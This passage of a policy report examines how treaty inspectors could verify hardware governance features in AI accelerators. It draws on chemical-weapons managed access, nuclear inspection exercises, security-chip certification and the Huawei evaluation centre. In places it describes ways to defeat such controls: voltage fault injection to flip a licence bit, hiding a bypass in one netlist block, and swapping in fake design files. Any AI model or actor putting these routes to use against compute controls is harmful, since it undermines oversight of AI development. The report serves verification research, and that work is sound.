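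The remaining option that Baker and colleagues describe is disclosure that preserves confidentiality. A commercial example is BlindMarket, a system by Liu and colleagues intended to let a buyer verify a vendor's secret circuit before purchase without a third party. It also hides the buyer's specification, because a vendor could use it to work out the buyer's plans. Treaty inspectors similarly want to hide which backdoors they are looking for. According to Baker and colleagues, such technologies are secure only on equipment that the inspectors already have other reasons to trust. If a confidential check ran on the inspected party's own chips, those chips would need to pass inspection first, although cryptographic proofs about a hidden circuit might reduce that dependence on trusted chips.

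### Whether publication helps attackers

Anyone who can read the secure processor's design can look for ways to defeat it. In May 2026 Caspia Technologies (2026), which sells software for finding security flaws in chips, said its analysis of Caliptra's more than 300,000 lines of code had found 10 critical and over 50 high-priority items. The company was advertising the software that produced these ratings and gave details of only one kind of finding, so the count is weak evidence of how many flaws an attacker could use.

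An attacker can defeat a licence check by disturbing the chip's voltage at the right moment to flip a bit in the controller, which stores its current state as a few bits. Suppose it stores "locked" as 00 and "approved" as 01. Flipping one bit then approves the job. If the designer instead stores the two states as 000000 and 111111, and treats every other value as an alarm, the attacker must flip all six bits at once.

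Keeping the governance feature secret would not remove a flaw in it, and the designer would be best placed to find that flaw. That may be acceptable when the designer is defending its customers against criminals, but under a treaty the designer may be working for the party that inspectors are trying to catch, so a secret flaw would favour the cheat. Publication also brings in outside testers. In June 2026 Fraunhofer AISEC, a German security institute, became OpenTitan's official testing partner, according to lowRISC's *Fraunhofer AISEC Joins OpenTitan Coalition as an Official Security Testing Partner* (2026).

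The objection is stronger once the chips are in use. Baker and colleagues cite flaws in Apple's permanent start-up code that no update can repair. Every government would have access to a published flaw in a deployed secure processor at the same time. AI tools are also making flaws easier to find and exploit, which OpenTitan (2026) gives as a reason for adding hardware memory protection to its next version. Baker and colleagues propose that skilled attackers test any design before mass production, perhaps in an international competition. If the design were published, this testing could go on openly for years before a treaty depended on it.

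### How deep the block sits

The interlock could go in several places, and those closer to the processor expose more of the designer's work. An Nvidia H100 exchanges about 3 terabytes a second with its memory, 900 gigabytes a second with neighbouring accelerators over Nvidia's NVLink connections, and 128 gigabytes a second over PCIe, the standard link towards the wider network. An interlock at the memory could monitor almost all the data the accelerator uses, but its makers would need to know how the accelerator and memory fit together inside one package. At NVLink, they would need details of a proprietary technology. Baker and colleagues therefore consider taps at either place very difficult. Connections between servers are slower and more modular, and their specifications are more open, but inspectors would learn less from them.

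Encrypting traffic deeper in the chip also slows the chip more. Petrie and Aarne estimate that encrypting all of an H100's memory traffic would take the equivalent of about 11 per cent of the chip's computing power, compared with 3 per cent for NVLink and half a per cent for PCIe, though dedicated circuits might be more efficient.

The proposal limits exposure by separating the guarantee processor from the fast circuits around it. The designer would build the high-speed connection and keep its design private. The public processor would control the encryption and read data from a buffer, a small temporary store on the data path. This reduces what the designer must publish, but inspectors would have to verify that the buffer captured all the data passing through the connection. A licence check like the one in the example needs only the program and a few control signals, so it requires less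 disclosure than a rule that depends on monitoring the data.

### Accelerators already in use

Nobody can add a block to a finished chip. Petrie and Aarne estimate that manufacturers would need one to four years to put the feature into all leading designs, and that older chips would take another 2.7 to 3.9 years to stop being useful for the most advanced AI work. If manufacturers started in January 2027, the changeover would end between late 2030 and late 2034.

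Some components around the accelerator can be replaced, and Petrie and Aarne think the network card is the most promising place for a governance feature. It encrypts data leaving the server, and Amazon already fits its own cards to servers built around Nvidia's accelerators. A third party could design an open card without changing the accelerator, and Petrie and Aarne expect deployment within two to four years if integration proves easy. Nvidia's accelerators also contain a control processor with access to the whole chip, and new firmware could give it governance functions. This would be even faster, but the chip's designer would have to sign the firmware, and auditors would find it harder to check because the underlying chip's design is closed.

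A network card can't do everything the secure processor in the example does. Jobs reach an accelerator from its host computer, and accelerators in the same server can exchange data over NVLink, so an unlicensed job that fits inside one server would bypass the card. The card could still block that server from connecting to thousands of others, which may be enough for a treaty that limits only the largest training runs. It is also easier to remove than a circuit on the accelerator's own silicon, so inspectors would need the enclosure or regular visits to know it was still there.

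## Managed access under the Chemical Weapons Convention

Even if the secure processor's design is public, inspectors still need evidence about the scheduler and the other private circuits around it. Arms-control treaties have handled similar problems through managed access, meaning negotiated rules that let inspectors see enough to judge compliance while the inspected party hides unrelated secrets. The Chemical Weapons Convention, in force since 1997, has some of the most detailed rules of this kind. Ordinary chemical plants can make chemical weapons, so inspectors from the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) visit private factories that have trade secrets to protect.

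### Steps of a challenge inspection

Under Article IX of the Chemical Weapons Convention, a member state that suspects another of cheating may request a challenge inspection of any place on the other's territory, declared or not. The accused state cannot veto the inspection. The OPCW's Executive Council can stop it only within 12 hours of receiving the request, and only if three-quarters of its members find the request frivolous, abusive or clearly outside the treaty's scope. Neither state takes part in that decision.

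Part X of the Chemical Weapons Convention's Verification Annex, *Challenge Inspections Pursuant to Article IX*, sets out the procedure. The requesting state names the state to be inspected, the point of entry, the size and type of the site, and the suspected breach, and gives the information behind its suspicion. The OPCW's Director-General then picks a team that includes no national of either state. The requesting state may send an observer, who sees only what the inspected state permits.

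The inspected state learns the location at least 12 hours before the team lands. The state that requested the inspection proposes a perimeter, which must run at least 10 metres outside any building and may not cut through a security fence. The inspected state can propose a different perimeter if it encloses the whole of the first. If the two sides still disagree after 24 hours, the inspected state must get the team to its own proposed perimeter within 36 hours of the landing. They can negotiate there for another 72 hours, after which the inspected state's perimeter becomes final.

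The host and the inspectors monitor the site's exits while they negotiate. Within 12 hours of the inspectors' landing, the host must start recording vehicles that leave the site. Once the inspectors reach the perimeter, they photograph the traffic themselves and may inspect departing vehicles under managed access. They may also take air, soil and effluent samples up to 50 metres outside the perimeter. They may not search people or their private cars.

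The host must let the inspectors in no later than 108 hours after they land. Including the 12 hours' notice, an undeclared site can have five days to prepare. A declared plant has less time, because the host must bring the team to the perimeter within 24 hours and open the site after a briefing of at most three hours. The inspection may then last up to 84 hours, or longer if the host agrees.

Inside the site, the inspectors and the host negotiate what the inspectors may see. The host may remove sensitive papers from offices, shroud equipment, log off computers and switch off instrument displays. It may restrict sample analysis to checking whether chemicals on the treaty's lists, or their breakdown products, are present. If there are many sensitive buildings, it may ask the inspectors to choose a certain number or percentage of them to enter, and they can choose rooms within a building the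 same way. In exceptional cases it may admit only individual inspectors to part of the site.

A host that hides an object or room must make every reasonable effort to show by other means that it is unrelated to the suspected breach, for instance by lifting part of a shroud or letting an inspector look in from the doorway. The host may also protect its national security, but may not use that right to conceal a violation. The inspectors cannot enforce these rules on the spot. They can only record in their report how much access they had and whether it was enough, and leave the Executive Council to draw conclusions.

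### Routine visits to declared plants

Most industry inspections are routine and don't require anyone to make an accusation. Companies declare what they make, and inspectors visit to check the declarations, according to guidance from DESNZ, the British energy department that runs the Convention's inspections in the UK. A facility agreement can set the terms in advance, including which areas inspectors enter, which records they read, where they take samples and what instruments they use. In a later challenge inspection of the same plant, inspectors would have unimpeded access within those terms and would have to negotiate only for anything beyond them.

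In *The Chemical Weapons Convention* (1993), a study for the US Congress, the Office of Technology Assessment expected routine inspections to make challenge inspections at declared plants largely unnecessary, since governments would not want to waste a challenge on a site that inspectors already visited.

Routine inspections are a closer model than challenge inspections for checking a governance feature in chips. Inspectors would usually know which company designed an accelerator and which foundry made it, and they would have the same questions about every new model. Years before the first visit, a facility agreement could name the files the designer must show, the room where inspectors read them and the software they may run. Challenge inspections would be more useful for a suspected secret chip plant.

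### What happens to the information afterwards

The OPCW's *Annex on the Protection of Confidential Information*, usually called the Confidentiality Annex, governs how inspectors handle the information they collect. Information is confidential if the state that supplied it says so, or if the Director-General judges that releasing it could do damage. The OPCW classifies it as Restricted, Protected or Highly Protected, and gives staff access only where their work requires it. Plans and photographs needed only for inspecting one plant can be kept locked up there. Inspectors may not record incidental information unrelated to compliance.

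The policy that implements the annex defines information broadly. A draft of the policy in the Preparatory Commission for the OPCW's *Expert Group on Confidentiality Eighth Report* (1995) counted chemical samples as information and noted that inspectors' clothes and belongings could carry information out of a site. The draft also barred states from labelling something confidential to conceal a violation.

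OPCW staff sign secrecy agreements that last for their employment and five years afterwards. States receive the names, nationalities and qualifications of proposed inspectors and can refuse individuals. If a state alleges a leak, the Director-General must investigate, may discipline the person responsible and, in serious cases, may lift their immunity from national courts. Disputes between a state and the OPCW go to a special commission, to which member states appointed 20 people in 1997, according to the OPCW's *Operating Procedures of the Confidentiality Commission* (1997).

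These protections do little for a company once its secrets leak. The annex exempts the OPCW itself from liability, and the 1995 expert group left compensation for further study. Prosecution depends on finding the inspector in a country willing to try the case. The Office of Technology Assessment pointed out that a company's first sign of theft may be a foreign competitor selling the same product more cheaply, which does not show who stole the process or when.

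The best-known confidentiality breach at the OPCW involved an internal engineering assessment of the 2018 attack in Douma, Syria, not trade secrets. The assessment, which conflicted with the organisation's official findings, appeared online in May 2019. In February 2020, investigators working for the Director-General concluded that two former inspectors had broken their confidentiality obligations. The case shows that a secrecy agreement may not stop an inspector from disclosing information they think the public should know.

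Outsiders are also a threat. In April 2018 Dutch intelligence officers caught four Russian military intelligence officers beside the OPCW's headquarters with equipment for breaking into its wireless network. A treaty body that kept the netlists of every leading accelerator would be at least as attractive a target.

### Industry's fear of spies

Large American chemical companies supported the treaty but feared that it would let in competitors' spies. According to the Office of Technology Assessment, a trained visitor could read a process's temperature and pressure from instrument panels, identify suppliers from container labels, and possibly work out how the process works from the arrangement of the pipes.

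At a trial inspection of a Monsanto plant in Luling, Louisiana, the team included a Monsanto engineer who did not know the plant and had been told to act as a spy. By looking around and reading the plant's records, he learned enough about the process to save a competitor significant time and money. According to the study, this might be a worst case, because he spent two and a half days spying, had no inspection duties and was supervised less closely than his colleagues.

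The study concluded that inspections would add only marginally to the espionage that chemical companies already faced. A rival would have to place an agent on the team inspecting the right plant and tell the agent what to look for, and bribing an employee would be easier. Companies could also protect themselves cheaply, sometimes with a piece of tape over a label or gauge instead of a costly shroud. But the study warned that people with industrial experience, who were the best qualified to inspect a plant, were also the best equipped to steal its secrets.

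Congress dealt with the compensation gap in the 1998 law that put the Convention into effect in the United States. The law lets a company sue the American government if an OPCW inspector takes or reveals its proprietary information. Once the company has made an initial case, the government has to disprove it. The law also exempts confidential business information from public-records requests, with some exceptions, and forbids sending samples to laboratories abroad. Another clause lets the president refuse an inspection that may threaten national security. The Convention contains no such right, so the clause protects American secrets but weakens the treaty.

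The OPCW has since carried out thousands of routine industry inspections, and no chemical company is publicly known to have lost a trade secret through one. This is encouraging, although companies do not always discover a theft and have little reason to announce one. Inspectors also ask for less in a routine industry inspection than they would when checking for a governance feature, because they mainly want to confirm that a plant makes what its owner declared.

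The harder test, a real challenge inspection, has not taken place. Tucker (2002) recorded in *The Conduct of Challenge Inspections Under the Chemical Weapons Convention* that nobody had requested one by August 2002, although the United States had repeatedly accused Iran of violations and Cuba had accused the United States. He listed fear of a retaliatory request and the need to protect intelligence sources among the considerations that would influence any decision on whether to request an inspection. No request since then is publicly known. *Requesting a Challenge Inspection Against Syria Under the Chemical Weapons Convention* (2019) argues that the United States and its allies should have made one in April 2018 instead of bombing Syrian sites. In November 2026 Britain accused Russia of using riot-control agents as weapons in Ukraine and called for the OPCW to identify those responsible,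 according to DESNZ's *Statement to the 31st Session of the Conference of the States Parties*.

Evidence about the procedure therefore comes from rehearsals. By 2002, at least eight countries had held trial challenge inspections, with teams of about ten people, too few for a large military or chemical site. British officials concluded from their trials that a host can offer some form of access to any building, however sensitive, a lesson directly relevant to chipmakers. They also found that inspectors became suspicious when a host seemed too helpful, because they felt the host was steering them.

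### The UK-Norway exercises

Britain and Norway tested managed access for dismantling nuclear warheads, where the secrets are more dangerous. Under the Non-Proliferation Treaty, a nuclear-armed state may not help others to build a weapon, so it cannot simply show foreign inspectors the warheads it is dismantling. The UK-Norway Initiative's *Further Research into Managed Access of Inspectors* describes the three exercises the two governments held after they began working on the problem in 2007.

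The first two exercises, in 2008 and 2009, took place in Norway. In the scenario, Torland, an invented nuclear state, had promised to dismantle its last ten bombs and invited inspectors from Luvania, an invented state without nuclear weapons, to follow the dismantlement of one. Norwegians played Torland and the British played Luvania, so each team had to argue from the other's position. A cobalt-60 radiation source stood in for the bomb's core. The organisers told both teams to cooperate.

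For the third exercise, in December 2010, the countries swapped roles and moved to a low-security building at a site of Britain's Atomic Weapons Establishment. The organisers told the hosts to put security first, to act as if they had little experience of inspections, and to respond to requests rather than offer help. Some of the Norwegian inspectors had been OPCW inspectors.

On the first day, the inspectors asked for maps, a satellite fix on their position and details of how the bombs would travel. Torland refused all three. It limited each visit to four people and 75 minutes, and insisted on supplying and operating all the equipment. On the second day, guards searched the inspectors, escorts kept them on marked walkways, and shrouds covered anything sensitive. The 75 minutes included the time inspectors spent changing into protective clothing. The inspectors had not expected this, because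 they thought "the facility" meant one room, while the hosts meant the whole building.

The inspectors achieved their formal objectives but had little confidence in the results. They could not identify routes by which someone might remove a bomb unseen. Torland would not tell them how the container was built, so they could not judge how well a seal on it would work, or whether the hosts could fool a radiation detector placed beside it. The two countries were developing a detector that would keep its readings hidden from the inspectors. The 2010 team had done much the same job as a team working with a cooperative host, but trusted its findings far less.

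The most useful idea from 2010 for chip inspectors was a way to check the seals for tampering, which the inspectors feared because Torland supplied them. The inspectors picked two sets at random from Torland's stock. They took one set home to cut apart, and the hosts fixed the other to the container. Torland did not know in advance which seals would be tested, so it would have risked detection if it had altered many of them. The execution was flawed because both sides at times lost sight of the second set before it reached the container.

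### The centrifuge halls

For four decades, inspectors at uranium enrichment plants have worked around a secret machine design. These plants use thousands of centrifuges to concentrate the form of uranium that sustains a chain reaction. The product fuels power stations at low concentrations but can fuel a bomb at high ones. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) had to make sure that a civilian plant was not producing bomb material, but the operators did not want its inspectors near the machines, whose rotor and bearing designs were commercial secrets that could also help someone build a secret plant.

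The Hexapartite Safeguards Project, which ran from 1980 to 1983, produced a compromise between the IAEA, its European counterpart Euratom, and six countries that had centrifuge technology. Inspectors could ask to enter a centrifuge hall several times a year without advance warning, and the operator had to admit them within two hours. They followed an agreed route, looking for changes to the pipework or extra equipment for feeding in and drawing off uranium. The project rejected the alternative of keeping inspectors outside the halls and relying only on measurements of the uranium entering and leaving.

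The arrangement works because inspectors can find the evidence without seeing the secret rotors, which are hidden inside casings. To make bomb-grade uranium, an operator would normally reconnect the machines or run the material through them again, which leaves traces in the pipes, the flows or the uranium itself. Two hours is enough time for an operator to cover equipment but not to reconnect a hall full of centrifuges.

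The rotors were no longer completely secret by then. In the 1970s Abdul Qadeer Khan, who worked for a Dutch contractor, had taken centrifuge designs to Pakistan. Like the thief in the Google case, he had access through his job, which supports the view in the chemical study that inspectors are rarely a spy's easiest route. But inspectors who saw inside the machines would have given spies a second route.

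### Applying the measures to chips

Suppose a facility agreement used Part X's measures at the company that designed the example accelerator and at the foundry that made it.

| Measure | At the design office | At the foundry |
|---|---|---|
| Removing papers | Hides product plans, prices and customer lists | Hides order books and records of how many chips fail |
| Shrouding equipment | Covers prototypes of unreleased chips | Covers labels that link wafers to customers |
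| Logging off computers | Hides other projects, but also the netlist unless one computer stays on | Hides process recipes on the machines' screens |
| Reporting only presence or absence | A program reports only whether a path bypasses *approve* | An instrument reports only whether a mask matches the declared layout |
| Letting inspectors choose a sample | Some blocks of the netlist | Some masks, wafers or finished chips |
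| Admitting a single inspector | One expert reads the design | One expert compares a mask with the layout |

Removing papers, covering equipment and logging off computers work well for protecting secrets unrelated to the governance feature. Inspectors do not need to know what Nvidia plans to sell in two years, what TSMC charges Apple, or which gases TSMC uses to etch a transistor. A foundry could also follow the centrifuge model if the treaty limited how many accelerators it made. Inspectors would walk an agreed route, count wafer carriers labeled with code names and compare the totals with the foundry's declaration, while the recipes stayed hidden. They would lose some time changing into clean-room suits, as the Norwegians did in 2010. Covering control panels might also interrupt production, a problem the Office of Technology Assessment foresaw in chemical plants.

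The design itself is much harder to protect. A chemical company can show that it complies without disclosing its most sensitive files. The study expected firms to rely first on visual inspection and samples, because letting inspectors read production records arguably carried the greatest risk to trade secrets. Chip inspectors have to start with the records, because those are the main evidence.

The host's duty to offer other evidence is also much less useful for chips. Lifting the corner of a shroud may show that a tank is too small to be a reactor or that a crate contains no shells, but uncovering part of a block of gates tells an inspector only about that part. The host could instead offer behaviour tests, power measurements and interviews with engineers, but none of these would reveal a dormant circuit that waits for one 64-bit value.

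Random selection works when a cheater must alter many objects. Inspectors could adapt the seal procedure to accelerators by choosing two groups from a delivery, taking one apart and allowing the other into use. Random selection would work less well on the netlist. Suppose a designer divides the netlist into 1,000 blocks and lets the inspectors choose 50 to read. If the bypass is in one block, they have a 5 per cent chance of choosing it. If the bypass needed changes in 20 blocks, they would have nearly a two-in-three chance of finding at least one. A cheating designer will try to fit the bypass into one block, and reading more blocks to improve the odds would reveal more of an honest designer's work.

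An answer limited to presence or absence would reveal much less. The chemical version uses a "blinded" instrument, which compares a sample with a stored library and displays only the treaty chemicals it finds. Critics objected that an analyst usually has to examine the underlying data, and that an instrument with a fixed library would miss a new poison. A chip checker could avoid part of the second problem by testing a general rule, such as that no signal starts the cores unless *approve* is on, instead of relying on a library of known backdoors. But the inspectors would need to know that the program had not been rigged and that the netlist it read was the one the foundry used.

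Even if inspectors were allowed to read the whole design, software would have to do most of the reading. An inspector who checked one gate per second for the full 84 hours of a challenge inspection would check only 302,400 gates, on a chip with 80 billion transistors. A host that supplied the computer could make it display a clean design. Inspectors could pick a computer at random from the host's stock and take a second one away to examine, as with the seals, though malicious code is harder to find than a fault in a seal. They would also have to leave any notes behind for review, and could keep working files in a locked container at the site, as inspectors did in an American trial inspection at a chemical plant.

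A perimeter would not secure design files either. Guards at the gate can stop a truck loaded with drums, but they cannot stop an engineer from deleting a file or copying it abroad over a network. The Convention's five days would be ample time to prepare a false file, and even the two hours allowed at a centrifuge hall would be enough to swap in one prepared in advance. Toxic chemicals leave traces in soil and drains, but the host may be able to edit every trace of a netlist. Inspectors would therefore need some record of the file from before they asked to see it.

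The 1993 study advised chemical companies to keep records on treaty chemicals separate from their other records, so that an audit would not expose unrelated products. Similarly, a chip designer could put the circuits that start jobs in dedicated blocks, so that inspectors could examine them without seeing the rest of the design. Inspectors would still need a way to check the hidden part for other routes to the cores.

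Refusals would also be hard to interpret. A chemical company that refuses to let inspectors see any of a building attracts suspicion, since the British trials suggest that an honest host can always offer something. But every chip designer has a commercial reason to refuse access to its cores, so a refusal is weak evidence of cheating. A treaty could count refusal as a violation anyway, but chipmakers and their governments would then be unlikely to accept the treaty.

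The Confidentiality Annex would be easier to apply to chips. A five-year secrecy period covers several generations of accelerators, and states could reject individual inspectors. But excluding nationals of both the accusing and the accused states would leave few people able to read an advanced chip design. Many of them work for companies in Taiwan, South Korea, Japan or the Netherlands that supply or compete with the chip's owners. Compensation would be more complicated. The 1998 American law lets companies sue their own government over a leak in the United States, but a leaked layout could also expose a British processor core and a Taiwanese manufacturing process.

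The remaining measure in the table, admitting a single inspector, avoids several of these difficulties. One person, or a small group, could read the whole design and tell the other inspectors only whether the governance feature was sound. The designer would expose its secrets to fewer people, but the other parties to the treaty would have to trust a report they could not check.

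## Independent laboratories that see the design for the inspectors

A small cleared team that reads the whole design on the inspectors' behalf is a trusted third party, meaning a person or body that both sides allow to see a secret and report on it. In the running example, the team would search the netlist and layout for any way to start the cores without a valid licence. The inspectors have to trust the team's competence and honesty, and they have to believe that the files it read describe the chips in the data centre.

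Laboratories already do something similar for the security chips in bank cards and passports. A British centre did it for network equipment made by Huawei, a Chinese company whose home government Britain distrusted.

### How laboratories certify security chips

Chip makers submit many of their security chips for evaluation under the Common Criteria, an international standard that six Western governments developed in the 1990s. The maker writes a security target, a document stating what the chip protects, against which attackers, and which parts of the chip do the protecting. It then hires a laboratory to check these claims. A certification body, such as Germany's Federal Office for Information Security, supervises the laboratory and issues the certificate. The laboratory needs accreditation under the general standard for testing laboratories and a licence from the certification body. Few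 laboratories hold a licence for security chips, because the work requires people who can attack a chip with lasers, probes and power measurements.

How much of the design the laboratory sees depends on the evaluation assurance level, or EAL, which runs from 1 to 7. At the lowest levels, the laboratory reads descriptions of the product and tests it. From EAL4 up, the developer must make the implementation available, which for a chip means hardware description code or layout data, and the laboratory examines a sample. At EAL6 and EAL7, the developer must show how the whole implementation corresponds to the design documents. EAL7 also requires formal mathematical descriptions of the design. Security chips usually reach EAL5 or EAL6, with the hardest grade of attack testing added.

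In that testing, the laboratory gives each successful attack points for the time, skill, equipment and inside knowledge it needed. A chip passes if every attack that works scores too high to be practical. A treaty laboratory would have to change this scoring, because when the suspected attacker is the designer, they already have the inside knowledge.

The laboratory also visits the design offices, mask makers, chip plants and packaging firms to check that no outsider could steal or alter the design there. The laboratory's own premises must meet similar rules. Its detailed findings go to the certification body and stay confidential. The public gets a certification report and usually a shortened security target. These name the chip version, the laboratory, the level reached and the conditions that users must follow, but they don't include the circuits.

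This is close to what treaty inspectors want, but the developer decides which parts of the chip the evaluation covers. An accelerator company could get a high-assurance certificate for the secure processor in the example and leave the scheduler out of scope. The certificate would be accurate even if the secure processor were a decoy. The developer also chooses and pays the laboratory, which is reasonable when it wants a secure product but much less so when it may be violating the treaty.

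Skilled laboratories miss flaws too. In 2017 researchers at Masaryk University in the Czech Republic found that a certified software library on Infineon chips generated weak keys, and Estonia had to suspend the certificates on about 760,000 identity cards. In 2024 Thomas Roche of the French firm NinjaLab described a flaw that leaked signing keys from other Infineon chips through their electromagnetic emissions. It had gone unnoticed for 14 years and through about 80 evaluations at the top grades of attack testing. Both flaws were accidents, and one that a designer hid on purpose would presumably be harder to find.

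### The Huawei centre in Banbury

The Huawei Cyber Security Evaluation Centre (HCSEC) opened in Banbury, Oxfordshire, in November 2010, under an agreement between Huawei and the British government. British telecoms operators were using Huawei's equipment, and the government wanted someone to look for weaknesses in it. Huawei owned the centre and employed its staff, while the government vetted them.

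In June 2013 Parliament's Intelligence and Security Committee questioned whether such a centre could be independent of Huawei's headquarters, and recommended moving its staff to GCHQ, the British signals-intelligence agency. Kim Darroch, then the National Security Adviser, rejected the move in the UK Government's *Huawei Cyber Security Evaluation Centre* (2013). He argued that having Huawei employ the staff was the best way to keep their complete access to its products, code and engineers. Huawei's confidentiality agreements with hundreds of suppliers would have restricted outsiders, and taxpayers might have become liable if GCHQ had placed itself between Huawei and its customers. A laboratory reviewing the design of an accelerator that contains licensed processor cores would face the same kind of agreements.

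Darroch instead proposed an oversight board, which began work in 2014. A senior GCHQ official chaired it, a Huawei executive was deputy chair, and the other members came from Huawei, the centre, government departments and telecoms operators. The board worked by consensus, but GCHQ had the final say. Members could not copy or disclose what they learned without the owner's written consent.

All staff needed Developed Vetting, the clearance that British intelligence officers hold. Vetting typically took six months, during which new recruits worked under escort. In 2017 the centre removed three recruits who failed vetting, according to the HCSEC Oversight Board's *Huawei Cyber Security Evaluation Centre (HCSEC) Oversight Board Annual Report 2018* (2018). It removed one more in 2018, when it had 38 staff, according to the board's *Annual Report 2019* (2019).

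In 2018 the centre moved to a new building that had to satisfy both sides. British security teams approved it for sensitive work, and Huawei's headquarters approved it to hold all of the company's source code. Staff could do their core work only in the building. When the pandemic limited how many people could be inside, product evaluations fell from 42 in 2019 to 24 in 2020.

The centre normally sent its findings at the same time to the National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC, a part of GCHQ), the affected operators and Huawei. If a flaw mattered to the whole country, the centre could withhold the details from Huawei until the British side had dealt with it. It did so in 2019, according to the HCSEC Oversight Board (2020). A treaty laboratory would also need a rule on who learns of flaws and when, because early knowledge of a flaw in a rival's chips is valuable.

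Ernst & Young audited the centre's independence every year. According to the HCSEC Oversight Board's *Annual Report 2021* (2021), the auditors found that in 2020 Huawei had delivered six of nine requested pieces of hardware late, a fault they had also reported before. The letter giving the centre's director authority over money and hiring had lapsed for a time in December, and a contractual matter had limited the NCSC's freedom to choose which products the centre examined. The board accepted that the late deliveries and the lapsed letter had done no harm. Still, a supplier could use the same means to slow down a laboratory without openly refusing anything. The audit covered budgets, hiring and planning, but not physical access, computer networks or the quality of the technical work, so it was not designed to catch a spy or a careless analyst.

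The centre was good at finding flaws. In 2018 it reported several hundred vulnerabilities and other issues to operators, many of them basic mistakes that an attacker could have used to disrupt a network. The NCSC did not believe that the Chinese state had caused them. But a deliberate flaw that imitates a careless one looks the same in the code, so the NCSC must have based this judgement partly on the general standard of Huawei's engineering.

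### Showing that the code was the real code

For years the centre could not show that the code it read was the code running in British networks. The obvious test was to compile the source code in Banbury and compare the result with the program Huawei had shipped. The two did not have to be identical, but the centre had to explain any difference.

Huawei's headquarters had been sending the centre only part of the source code. After the board demanded complete deliveries, which arrived by the end of 2017, every new package contained more code than before. Huawei also could not reliably build the same program twice from the same source. Its build machines held leftovers from earlier jobs, some of its tools gave varying results, and the centre could not easily recreate many of the build set-ups.

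Huawei and the centre picked four products and tried to fix the process. By mid-2018 one product built repeatably, but British operators could not use that version because it depended on other versions that were not in their networks. In 2019 the centre and the NCSC agreed that re-engineering the build process from scratch was a better use of effort. The board's 2020 report recorded matches for eight product builds, and Huawei promised matches for all its officially released network products sold in Britain from December 2020. The NCSC still called the matching a bespoke project that might not last. The board had also pointed out that a match does not show whether the code is secure.

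The eight matches came almost ten years after the centre opened, with a supplier that was cooperating and under pressure from its customers. The equivalent step would be harder for chips. A laboratory can run the design software again and compare files, but it cannot manufacture the chip again and compare the results. It would have to compare the silicon with the design, and Baker and colleagues list checking a scanned layout against the hardware description as an open research problem. Common Criteria evaluation doesn't solve this either, since it relies heavily on security checks at the developer's own sites.

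Each version of a design adds to the laboratory's work. In 2019 the centre had to analyse five versions of Huawei's 5G base station for four operators. Chip designers also revise a chip after its first production run, often by changing a few metal layers. The laboratory would have to examine every revision, because a few changed wires would be enough to connect *d* to the scheduler.

### What became of the centre

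The centre's main trouble came from a third country, the United States, which tightened its sanctions on Huawei in May 2020. The NCSC concluded that the new rules stopped Huawei from sending affected products and designs to the centre, because the centre was legally part of Huawei. In November 2020 Huawei and the NCSC moved the centre into a separate company that was not on the American sanctions list.

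The sanctions also meant that Huawei might have to build chips with new, untested design and manufacturing tools. The NCSC thought it might be impossible to gain confidence in equipment containing these chips even with enough staff, and it did not expect the centre to be able to hire enough. In October 2022 the UK Government's *Designated Vendor Direction under section 105Z1 of the Communications Act 2003* required operators to remove Huawei from their 5G networks by the end of 2027. After April 2023 they could use other Huawei equipment only if the centre, or a substitute that the government approved, had evaluated it.

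The board has published no annual report since 2021. City AM's *Dorries blamed as Huawei watchdog report goes unpublished for two years* repeated a Telegraph report that Nadine Dorries, then the culture secretary, had shelved the next one. It also said that work in Banbury continued. The new company was still filing documents in December 2023, according to Companies House's *Cyber Security Evaluations Limited*. The data site CorpSignals listed it as active in 2026, but that doesn't show how much code, if any, its staff still read.

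The centre's findings didn't settle whether Britain could trust Huawei. The government issued its 2022 order partly because, it said, Chinese law could compel Huawei to act against Britain, and could compel Huawei's employees to do so without the company's knowledge. Examining existing code cannot rule out such interference in the next update. A treaty laboratory would have a somewhat easier job, because a chip's circuits don't change after manufacture, although its firmware does. But the laboratory would also depend on the export rules of every country whose technology is in the chip.

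### Reading rooms run by the vendor

Some companies invite governments to read their code directly. Microsoft has done so for Windows since 2003 and later opened Transparency Centers in several cities, including Brussels and Beijing, where officials can read and search the code but not take it away. Kaspersky, a Russian antivirus company, opened its first centre in Zurich in 2018, after the American government banned its products from federal computers. Visitors can get a general briefing or read the code in detail. They can also watch the company rebuild a program from source and compare the result with the version on sale. Huawei took years to arrange this kind of comparison.

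These reading rooms cost little to run and expose little, because the vendor supplies the computers and keeps control of the code. But a visiting official has days or weeks, not the years the Banbury analysts had to develop their own tools. The Oversight Board said the analysts could not have examined Huawei's products effectively without tools that scanned everything. A visitor would probably not find a single extra OR gate in an accelerator.

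In June 2024 the Commerce Department banned sales of Kaspersky's software in the United States despite the company's openness. The main reason was the Russian government's power over the company, which a review of source code could not rule out. Vendors can also distrust the laboratories that review their code. In 2017 the American security company Symantec told Reuters that it had stopped letting a Russian laboratory review its code because the laboratory was not independent enough of the Russian government.

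### Rules for a treaty laboratory

American patent courts face a similar problem, because experts for one side often have to read the other side's designs. Under the model order of the federal court for Northern California, which covers hardware designs as well as software, experts read the files on a computer without internet access in a secured room and can print only limited amounts. Each side can object to the other's experts before they see anything. People who have read the secrets may not help to write patents in the same field until two years after the case ends. These rules protect companies from direct competitors, but they rely on a judge who can punish a breach, and no court has that power over two rival states.

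A treaty laboratory could borrow most of this, with changes:

- **Staff.** Both sides would vet every reader. Britain's vetting alone removed up to three new recruits a year from a team of fewer than 40. Two governments applying different tests would remove more, and either could reject the best candidates on purpose, so the treaty would have to limit the number of refusals.
- **Later work.** Two years is short for chips, since a new accelerator takes several years to design. The secrecy duty on chemical weapons inspectors lasts five years after they leave. A ban on working for chip companies for that long would deter most engineers unless the laboratory paid them for it.
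- **Leaks.** No laboratory could pay for the loss of a leading design, so the states would have to guarantee compensation. Payment should not depend on proving which employee was responsible. The laboratory could help to trace a leak by giving each reader a copy with slightly different, harmless details, though a careful thief would clean them out.
- **Rooms.** Files would stay on machines without outside connections, and both sides would search people leaving. The rooms might have to be large, because processing a modern design takes so many computers, and both sides would have to trust those machines. Readers would still carry home whatever they remembered.

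Mixed teams have a nuclear precedent. Since the early 1990s Argentina and Brazil, which had competing nuclear programmes, have run a joint agency in which Argentine inspectors visit Brazilian plants and Brazilian inspectors visit Argentine ones. Brazil has hidden the centrifuges at its enrichment plant behind panels, so even under this arrangement Argentine inspectors did not see the whole machine. In a chip laboratory, a mixed team would mean letting a rival state's engineers read an accelerator's cores, which is what the designer fears. One compromise would be to have engineers from third countries read the cores, while engineers from the two rivals work together on the secure processor, the scheduler and the software that searches for bypasses.

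### Who could read an accelerator

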